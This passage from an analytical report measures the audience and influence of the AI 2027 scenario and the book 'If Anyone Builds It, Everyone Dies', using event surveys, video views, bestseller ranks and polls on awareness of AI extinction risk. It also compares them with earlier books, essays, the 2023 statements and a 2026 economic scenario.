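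About 180 people came. The organisers had advertised mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list, but only 4 of the 89 people who completed both surveys were undergraduates. About half worked outside universities, and 15% were retired.

Before that evening, 82% of attendees had heard at least a moderate amount about the argument that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and only one person had heard nothing. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 40–60% if companies carried on largely unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though they weren't asked to assume that nobody would intervene.

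After the event, the median attendee chose 60–80%. But 54 of the 89 gave the same answer as before, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved the most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance that all nine would raise it would be 1 in 512. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

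So an hour of argument can persuade newcomers, at least for the evening, but very few attended. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares didn't follow up with anyone, so nobody knows whether the newcomers still held their new opinions a week later. The reactions of people who spend an evening at a lecture with this title are also a poor guide to the reactions of people who come across the same argument on YouTube or *War Room*.

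### Viewers and listeners

The largest audience, the people who watched 80,000 Hours' films, is among the least understood. Messinger wrote that the video team had no good data on who was watching or whether the films changed anyone's behaviour. She offered anecdotes instead. The channels of the musician Jacob Collier and Ali Abdaal, a YouTuber with 6.5 million subscribers, had subscribed. Yoshua Bengio had praised the AI 2027 film, and a person who interviews important people said AI 2027 was the one thing that had "cut through". These signs are encouraging for a new channel, but they aren't much evidence of new interest, since Abdaal already knew the team and Bengio had commented on a draft of the scenario.

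Comments are a poor guide too, since the film had only about 35,000 by December 2025, or one for every 250 views. New subscriptions were more common, at one for every 45 views, but they don't show what viewers thought of the scenario.

National surveys suggest that the film's YouTube audience was fairly young, and it was probably younger than the audience for a hardcover or a live interview on CNN. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, which jc-aiwiki summarises, 62% of those under 30 had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The share of Americans who regularly get news on YouTube rose from 23% in 2020 to 35% in a recent survey, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Neither survey was about the people who watched this film.

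The podcasts and television programmes haven't published audience profiles for their interviews either. There is one small clue about Patel's listeners. Abramovitch and Austin disagreed about whether to include him in their ranking of AI safety channels, so Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name their favourite AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Robert Miles, who has made videos on the subject for about ten years, and nobody mentioned Patel. People in the field apparently think of Patel as a general interviewer, so many of his listeners may have had no particular interest in AI risk before they heard Kokotajlo.

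For some purposes, who is in an audience matters more than its size. Abramovitch and Austin gave a random member of the world's population an influence score of 1 and suggested that an audience of just the American president might deserve a billion. The billion isn't a measurement, but there is a serious reason to weight people differently. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, argues that elites and institutions largely decide policy when most people don't care much about an issue. On that view, Vance's reading of AI 2027 could matter more than a million views if he acted on it.

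Both audiences were mostly English-speaking and probably mostly American. Both works came out first in English, and most of the interviewers were American, as were the bestseller lists the book reached. AI 2027 also reached other audiences through the BBC film and reports in Malaysia, India and China, and the book did so through translations, but few audience figures have been published for these.

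There may be large gaps within the English-speaking audience too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a course in Berkeley for online video creators. One of them, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok about AI and jobs. About 70% of her audience are women, and many of her followers are in East Africa or the African diaspora. She said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room", and thought her followers might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. This is one person's impression, and nobody has published figures on the sex, ethnicity or country of either work's audience to check it against.

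### How much the audiences overlapped

Some people came across AI 2027 more than once. Rodriguez expected some of her listeners to know the story already, so she told them where to skip ahead. 80,000 Hours promoted the film to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, many of whom had probably heard of the scenario that spring. But even if every subscriber had watched the film once, they would have accounted for less than 6% of its 8.9 million views.

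Overlap between audiences makes little difference to the total for AI 2027. If 3 million people watched the film and 300,000 watched Patel's interview, the combined audience was between 3 million (if everyone who watched the interview also watched the film) and 3.3 million (if nobody watched both).

Many of the book's early buyers already knew the argument. Shortly before publication, a forum post titled *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?* drew a reply from an organiser who had ordered 50 copies for Mox, a community venue, and was planning a signing with Soares. That order was 1% of the roughly 5,000 preorders. The post predicted that the book might bring an influx of people wanting to work on AI safety, and urged organisations to prepare courses and web pages for them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many came.

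The 2026 film of the book also drew on an audience that AI 2027 had helped to build. By the end of 2025, the channel had gained about 247,000 subscribers from its first two films, four-fifths of them from the one about AI 2027. These subscribers were among the people most likely to see the new film when Messinger and Floyd released it, so some of its million or more views probably came from people who already knew how AI 2027 ends.

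### Hours of attention

By December 2025 people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching the 80,000 Hours film about AI 2027. That is as much time as about 340,000 complete readings of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" would take. The book has about 60,000 words, which take 250 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult.

The calculation assumes that someone was watching whenever the film was playing, and that every reader finishes the book. The result also depends on reading speed, ranging from 280,000 readings at 200 words a minute to 420,000 at 300. Narration is also slower than reading. If Floyd speaks at 160 words a minute, his viewers heard as many words as about 220,000 readers of the book would have read.

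The film's viewing time was spread over 8.9 million views averaging 9.4 minutes each, and a reader would get through fewer than ten pages in 9.4 minutes. The film gave a very large number of people a short introduction, so the total viewing time does not mean that 340,000 people learned as much as they would have from reading the book's long argument.

An hour of watching may also be worth less than an hour of reading. Messinger's range runs from a third as much to a three-hundredth, and the result changes enormously across it.

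| Value of an hour of watching, in hours of reading | Complete readings equivalent to the film |
|---|---|
| 1 | 340,000 |
| 1/3 | 110,000 |
| 1/10 | 34,000 |
| 1/30 | 11,000 |
| 1/300 | 1,100 |

Her range fits this comparison only loosely, because part of the discount reflects how few viewers are people 80,000 Hours wants to advise, which doesn't matter for a book meant to warn everyone. The right discount for the book is probably nearer the top of her range than the bottom, though no one has tested what people remember from either.

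Estimates for other channels involve more guesswork. Patel's interview lasts more than three hours, and few people watch all of a video that long. Michaël Trazzi, the filmmaker who disputed Abramovitch and Austin's ranking, told them that viewers watched about 12% of his most popular podcasts on average. At that rate, people would watch 22 minutes of Patel's interview per view. The figure for the AI 2027 website assumes about four million visits of 2 minutes and 45 seconds each, the average length that Similarweb estimated for October.

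| Channel | Main assumption | Hours | Equivalent complete readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours film of AI 2027, to December 2025 | Messinger's total | 1,400,000 | 340,000 |
| AI 2027 website, 2025 | October's average visit held all year | 180,000 | 43,000 |
| Patel's interview on YouTube, to mid-2026 | Viewers watched 12% | 120,000 | 29,000 |
| The book, US print sales to 4 October 2025 | 16,600 copies, the most it can have sold, all read to the end | 69,000 | 16,600 |

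The film still ranks first by hours watched, but its lead is smaller than it is by views. It had about 27 times as many views as Patel's interview but only about 12 times as many hours. If Patel's viewers watched a third of the interview, the share Abramovitch and Austin assumed for most videos, the film had only about four times as many hours.

The book's total covers less than three weeks of American print sales, so it is much too low for the book as a whole. If 100,000 people eventually finished the book, they would spend about 420,000 hours reading it. Even the early printed copies would count for more than the film if an hour of watching were worth less than about a twentieth of an hour of reading. A discount that steep is well within Messinger's range, so the choice of discount can reverse the ranking.

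*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Abramovitch and Austin, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Evidence about what audiences did is even harder to find than evidence about who they were. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the spring of 2026, people in the industry blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post doesn't show that the book led to the attack, and one person's actions aren't evidence about the rest of its readers.

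### How long the interest lasted

In its first 15 days, the AI 2027 film gained an average of more than 130,000 views a day. It gained about 14,000 a day between late December and early March, and no more than about 10,000 between March and June. Daily views therefore fell by about nine-tenths within six months, then declined much more slowly. Patel's interview also kept drawing viewers, with half its views coming after the first few weeks. The book spent only a week on each hardcover list, but this can't fairly be compared with the video figures, because people buy a copy once and may not open it for months, while YouTube can recommend an old video to new viewers every day.

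Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a phrase relative to its own peak, should show when people became curious, but nobody seems to have published its figures for either title. The figures would need careful interpretation, because some people searching for "AI 2027" might be looking for a conference, and people often get the book's title slightly wrong.

Search data could easily mislead, as a chart of broader searches shows. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a question on LessWrong, points out that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. The jump came more than a month before the 80,000 Hours film was released on 9 July, though someone looking only at monthly totals might credit the film. The drop came the day after the BBC released its own film, when interest should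 have been rising. One commenter suggested that a European Commission consultation on AI rules, which opened on 6 June, was the cause, then admitted that its length didn't match the drop. Public curiosity usually fades gradually, so the sudden start and end may reflect a change in Google's data rather than in public interest.

Wikipedia publishes daily page views that could show how quickly people stopped looking up the authors and their works, but no one seems to have analysed them for this purpose. FlowingData (2025) quotes a Wikimedia Foundation estimate that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, partly because search engines and AI tools now answer questions directly. Page views don't count people who asked a chatbot what AI 2027 was, so a decline might exaggerate how much interest had faded.

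### Awareness of extinction risk

Almost two years before AI 2027, a large minority of Americans already said they were worried about AI causing human extinction when pollsters asked. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That June, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) tested whether the public agreed with the open statement that AI leaders had just signed.

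The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has tried to measure how many people name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. It asks 300 Americans at a time to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. Its latest results are in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk).

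| Survey | Named AI unprompted | Approximate margin of error | Published by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points | Neither work |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points | Neither work |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points | Neither work |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points | Both works |
| Summer 2026 or soon after | 34% | ±5 points | Both works |

The margins assume random samples, but the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and they may follow technology more closely than others. The rise since 2024 is still too large to be explained by chance alone. The group calls its own method rough and says that some participants don't take the questions seriously. A reader commenting on *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Existential Risk Observatory's report on the December survey, objected that people may know the argument about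 AI but rank other dangers higher. The survey's author agreed but doubted that this affected the results much.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the same month of 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned, while only 12% of the Observatory's participants thought of AI unprompted. People can also name a danger without worrying much about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships.

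Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months between the April 2024 and December 2025 surveys, when both works came out. It then rose by 10 points in about half that time, when neither work was new. The Observatory guesses that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI systems caused the latest rise, and it doesn't mention either work. The two works may have contributed by supplying arguments that journalists and video makers used later, but the timing doesn't suggest that they did.

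Polls like these cannot isolate the effect of either work, because too much else was happening and nobody asked participants what they had read or watched. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found opinion of AI souring that March, amid worries about jobs, politics, the military and data centres. Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone. According to Forlini (2026), the post had more than 150 million views within two days. That is about 14 times as many as the AI 2027 film had gained in its first year, though a view on X can mean only that someone scrolled past. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction,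 so many of them had evidently not learned this from AI 2027 or the book.

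## How the reach compares with earlier writing on AI risk

Writers had been warning the public about superintelligence for years before 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did well compared with earlier books on the subject, but not unusually well, since two of them had also made *The New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list. AI 2027 stands out more, mainly because the 80,000 Hours film got two million views in 15 days. A video explaining the ideas in one of the earlier books had about 900,000 after a year and a half.

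### Four earlier books

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a superintelligence would try to protect itself and gather resources whatever its final goal was, because both help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on a version of this argument. *Superintelligence* ranked 17th on the *New York Times* monthly list of best-selling science books for August 2014. Oxford University Press advertises the paperback simply as a "New York Times bestseller", the same phrase that appears on the paperback of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

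The rank of *Superintelligence* may understate the demand for it. That August, Elon Musk recommended the book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and booksellers ran out of copies. Bill Gates also recommended it, and in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, a reading list from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, describes *Superintelligence* as the work that "launched modern AI safety concerns". The book owes that reputation more to its influential readers than to the size of its readership.

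Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for a wider public. He describes twelve possible futures, from utopias to extinction, and asks readers which they would prefer. His publisher sent him on a tour of five American cities, according to Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*. Musk recommended this book too. About a week after its release, it was 34th on the independent bookshops' list published by the American Booksellers Association (2017). It spent two weeks on the *Times* hardcover nonfiction list and peaked at 11th, according to the Bestseller Observatory (*Life 3.0*). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached 8th on the same list but stayed for only one week.

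Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, pointed out that these are the odds of Russian roulette, and speculated that Ord had wanted a number alarming enough to attract money and attention, but not so high that people gave up. Yudkowsky and Soares later put near-certain death in their title and still had a bestseller, so a hopeless-sounding message doesn't necessarily drive buyers away.

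Hachette Book Group's description of the paperback of *The Precipice* opens with praise from *The Sunday Times*, not with a bestseller claim. Publishers like to lead with a good bestseller rank, so the book probably didn't get one in America, though this is weak evidence.

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the closest match to the book because its launch was so similar. MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. AI is one of his topics, along with the collapse of civilisation, economic stagnation and whether it is good to create more happy people. He began asking supporters for preorders about four months before publication, as MIRI did three years later, and offered video calls to eight randomly chosen buyers. He wanted to show booksellers that it wasn't "just another philosophy book", so that they would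 stock more copies than they had of *Superintelligence*. He also cited research finding that a place on the *Times* list raised a title's first-year sales by 13 or 14 percent on average, and first-time authors' sales by 57 percent.

According to LibraryAware, *What We Owe the Future* reached number seven on the hardcover nonfiction list, one place above the best position of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But it came out in August 2022, when a high rank required fewer sales. In the last full week before its release, the ninth-place book on the BookScan chart sold 3,443 copies (Publishers Weekly, 2022), compared with 9,217 in the first week of *If Anyone Builds It*. *If Anyone Builds It* placed 13th that week, with sales of probably at least 5,000. Those sales would have put it ninth or higher in mid-August 2022.

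The quiet spell was over by the end of that August, when Jared Kushner's memoir debuted at number one with 46,368 copies and the third-place title sold 18,811, according to Publishers Weekly. A launch two weeks later would have faced much stronger competition.

Scott Alexander later wrote that *What We Owe the Future* had "sold only 100,000 copies in the whole world", according to an index of the book's mentions on his blog. This is a round, second-hand figure, not a publisher's count. If it is about right, MacAskill's book sold more copies than most Manifold bettors expected *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to sell in its first year, though over a longer period. MacAskill's subject was broader, which may have helped, and the press liked his book better. Kelsey Piper's review in Asterisk described the public reception of *What We Owe the Future* as broadly positive, whereas reviewers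 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were sharply divided.

### The dispute over bulk orders

The *Times* marked MacAskill's book with a dagger on its list to indicate bulk orders. Members of the effective altruism movement started asking how many copies their own organisations had bought. One asked how much of the book's rank came from bulk buying by organisations MacAskill was affiliated with, or by groups those organisations funded, such as student groups.

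Someone from the launch team replied that MacAskill was doing a couple of events where every guest got a copy. University groups had also placed large orders early in the summer for their autumn reading groups. The team had encouraged early sales partly because the publisher planned a print run typical of philosophy books, and a reprint could take more than a month. These orders made up "a minority of sales". Another member asked whether that meant just under half or closer to 1%, which readers would need to know to judge the rank. This member also doubted that bulk orders from affiliated groups were the only way to avoid a shortage.

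The campaign defined the "organic" sales it most wanted as orders of 20 copies or fewer from individual accounts, with no giveaway or reimbursement. One organiser's order of 50 copies for the venue Mox would not have met that definition. MIRI mostly asked people to buy one copy each, and nobody has shown that bulk orders made a large difference to the book's rank. There has also been little public argument about them, perhaps because the book's supporters had seen the earlier argument.

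A second dispute was over the promotional budget for *What We Owe the Future*, which Torres (2022), in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, put at roughly $10 million. In another article, Torres cited an unnamed person who said that MacAskill's team had "floated" $10 million as a ceiling and that one publicity firm was getting $12,000 a month. The second claim is much weaker, because a ceiling is the most a team might spend. One sceptic worked out that six months of publicity at that rate would cost $72,000, so it would take nearly 140 such firms to spend $10 million.

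The true figure could still have been large, because advertising costs more than publicists do and Piper wrote that advertisements for *What We Owe the Future* were everywhere. For comparison, MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 on all its work, including the book. The $10 million figure had already spread, though. One reader commented under Torres's article, "How'd this guy get $10,000,000 to promote his book?"

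Torres's broader complaint was that MacAskill had softened his message to market it. In 2019 MacAskill had considered defining longtermism as the view that people should be most concerned about long-run outcomes. He thought this view was probably right, but he chose a weaker definition, that people should be particularly concerned about them, because it would appeal to more of the public and more policymakers. A less hostile reader might think MacAskill was looking for a claim that more people could accept, as Soares did when he told Mounk that extinction was "the most likely outcome".

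Yudkowsky and Soares did the opposite and put their strongest claim on the cover. Both books still reached the top ten with similar preorder drives. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a well-organised following matters more in the first week than whether the title is gentle or frightening.

Critics have since made the same charge about AI risk more widely. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, complained about the "propaganda money" behind opposition to the technology. Fortune (2025) reported that the money came largely from effective altruists, and noted that Sacks had long opposed regulating AI. He runs a venture capital firm, so his own interests are also a reason for caution.

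### Essays and scenarios online

Books at least have sales charts. Essays are harder to compare because they reached people through such different channels.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would produce things that could copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares now ask of AI developers. Many of Joy's readers read the essay in print, and a magazine's circulation measures copies of the whole issue, not readers of one article. Even an exact circulation figure therefore can't be compared with the number of visitors to the AI 2027 website.

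In January 2015 Tim Urban explained superintelligence in two long posts on his blog, *Wait But Why*, with stick-figure drawings. He drew heavily on Bostrom, so people who would not have finished *Superintelligence* could learn its main argument from him, much as YouTube viewers later learned the plot of AI 2027 from Floyd. Ten years later, MIRI chose Urban to talk to Soares at its first event for people who had preordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

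Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is the most useful comparison, because AI 2027 is its sequel. He posted it without a dedicated website, film or publicity team. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander recalls that hardly anyone except researchers and a few hobbyists had talked to an AI at the time. Even they couldn't get it to hold a conversation, he writes, and it took them great effort to get it to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. Readers in 2021 had little reason to take the later years of the forecast seriously. The post's reputation grew as people could compare it with what had happened, which helped AI 2027 more than the post itself.

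Alexander also named two earlier detailed scenarios, by L Rudolf L and Josh C. He thought AI 2027 improved on them because it had more detail and showed more of its reasoning.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and he expected a race with China and heavy government involvement. These are also the main elements of AI 2027, and Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner about them too. But *Situational Awareness* is an essay of about 165 pages that has no characters and doesn't end with everyone dying, so a filmmaker has less material to adapt.

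The Australian National University's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of reading and viewing, includes three videos based on Aschenbrenner's essay. The compiler considered the essay influential and thought it had held up well. The list also links to AI 2027, with the comment that it "gives a high probability of AI destroying humanity within the next ten years", followed by a warning about distressing content. AI 2027 gives no such probability, and humanity survives in one of its endings. Students who read only the list would get the same wrong idea of AI 2027 as many newspaper readers did.

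### The statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute counted more than 30,000 signatures. Signing takes more commitment than viewing because it is a public endorsement, but most people who heard about the letter on the news had no reason to sign it.

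Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A reporter asked about the article at a White House briefing the next day. The article contains most of what alarmed reviewers of the book two and a half years later.

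In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is only 22 words long and gives no reasons, but a news report could quote it in full, so almost everyone it reached could have read all of it. Most visitors to the AI 2027 website probably never got to 2026 in the story.

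The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys found that awareness of AI as an extinction risk was five percentage points higher in April 2023, after the pause letter and the *Time* article, than in December 2022. That rise was only just larger than chance would usually produce. ChatGPT also spread rapidly in those months, so the rise can't be attributed to the letter and the article alone.

### The figures side by side

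A dash in this table marks a missing figure. Only figures that use the same measure are comparable, so the signature counts can't be compared with the sales ranks.

| Work | Measure | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Monthly *Times* science list | 17th | *The New York Times* |
| *Life 3.0* (2017) | *Times* hardcover nonfiction list | 11th at best, two weeks | The Bestseller Observatory |
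| *The Precipice* (2020) | – | – | – |
| *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | *Times* hardcover nonfiction list | 7th, with a dagger for bulk orders | LibraryAware |
| *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | Copies sold worldwide | About 100,000 | Scott Alexander |
| The book (2025) | *Times* hardcover nonfiction list | 8th, one week | *The New York Times* |
| *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) | – | – | – |
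| Urban's two posts (2015) | – | – | – |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | – | – | – |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | – | – | – |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Website visitors in the first weeks | Almost a million | AI Futures Project |
| 80,000 Hours film of AI 2027 (2025) | Views by March 2026 | More than 10 million | 80,000 Hours |
| Pause letter (2023) | Signatures | More than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute |
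| Yudkowsky's *Time* article (2023) | – | – | – |
| One-sentence statement (2023) | Signatures | Hundreds | Center for AI Safety |

Most of the missing figures are for the essays, so the table cannot show that AI 2027 had more readers than Urban or Joy. It does show that the book's rank was in the normal range for a well-promoted book on this sort of subject, and that the AI 2027 film had a bigger audience than one would expect from the other figures.

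### What was different in 2025

Videos made by other people were the most important difference. Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute commissioned *Myths and Facts About Superintelligent AI* to explain *Life 3.0*, and the video had 900,000 views by March 2019, according to Net Literacy (2019). 80,000 Hours chose to make a film of AI 2027 and paid for it itself, without a commission from the AI Futures Project. The BBC and several YouTubers also made their own versions.

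80,000 Hours was already part of the AI risk community, though. MacAskill co-founded it, and it had encouraged people to work on AI risk for years. Its film is better evidence that this community had learned to make popular videos than that the wider public had found AI 2027 on its own. The BBC's version is stronger evidence of outside interest.

The community has since tried to produce many more video makers. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports on a month-long bootcamp of the same name in Berkeley, where nearly 60 content creators live rent-free and must each post a short video every day in July. Anyone who misses the 11:59 p.m. deadline has to leave. The videos can be as short as 15 seconds and about anything that isn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". If everyone stayed to the end, they would post about 1,800 videos. Together these could reach a large audience, but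 a 15-second video is too short to convey the plot of AI 2027.

Books had been given organised launches before, though scenarios had not. Asterisk's review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* lists a profile in *The New Yorker*, reviews in at least five major publications and, with slight exaggeration, "all the podcasts". Piper contrasted this with the modest launch of MacAskill's first book, and thought the difference showed how well connected his movement had become. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, called the campaign a "media blitzkrieg". MIRI publicised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in much the same way.

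Kokotajlo wrote one scenario in 2021 and led another, AI 2027, in 2025. Only the second launched with a designer website, a famous co-author, a three-hour podcast and an article in *The New York Times* on the first day. Comparing the two is the closest thing to a test of how much a launch matters, but other things had also changed by 2025. Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record and had publicly broken with OpenAI, and anyone could talk to an AI.

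That last change may matter as much as the launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three months after *What We Owe the Future* came out, so all four earlier books asked readers to worry about a kind of machine they had never used. By 2025 Floyd could assume that his viewers had chatted with one, and Yudkowsky could use real chatbots' behaviour as evidence. Familiarity can also weaken the warning, since a person who has watched a chatbot fail to count letters may find later systems less frightening.

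Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes it harder to attribute the later works' reach to chatbots alone. When the essay came out in 2024, the public was already using ChatGPT. Aschenbrenner also gave Patel a long interview, and other people made videos about the essay. It probably had a smaller general audience than AI 2027, though this isn't established. If so, the most obvious remaining explanations are AI 2027's story and the quality of the film.

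### A scenario without a takeover

In February 2026 another scenario spread even faster. James van Geelen and Alap Shah wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* for Citrini Research, which publishes investment research. It got millions of views within days. In the scenario, AI ruins the economy just by doing what its customers want. Nobody dies, and no AI system escapes or deceives its makers.

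In the story, companies first replace office workers with AI agents, which don't sleep or need health insurance. Output keeps rising, but the income goes to the owners of AI companies, who don't spend it the way the workers did. Van Geelen and Shah call this output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the economy. Businesses that charge people to handle tedious tasks, such as travel booking, tax preparation and routine legal work, lose their customers to AI agents. Software companies then default on their loans, and former professionals take gig work, which pushes down wages there too. People with good credit begin to have trouble paying their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its peak.

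Newspapers reported that the scenario had pushed down the share prices of major technology and financial companies. This doesn't show that most readers believed it, because prices fall for many reasons and a few nervous investors can move them. Investors in China reportedly took little notice. Economics writers attacked its logic, and some found it extreme and improbable. Van Geelen and Shah had told readers it was a scenario, not a prediction, but like Kokotajlo and his co-authors, they found that distinction hard to convey.

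Citrini's readers could sell shares as soon as they finished if they found the story plausible, and the reaction was publicly visible in share prices. Selling shares would not protect someone who believed AI 2027 from Agent-4. The AI 2027 team had no comparable measure of how many readers believed the scenario, and its website took up to eight months to reach 9 million page views. Citrini showed that a text-only scenario with a year in its title could reach millions in a few days when it threatened readers' jobs and savings rather than their lives.
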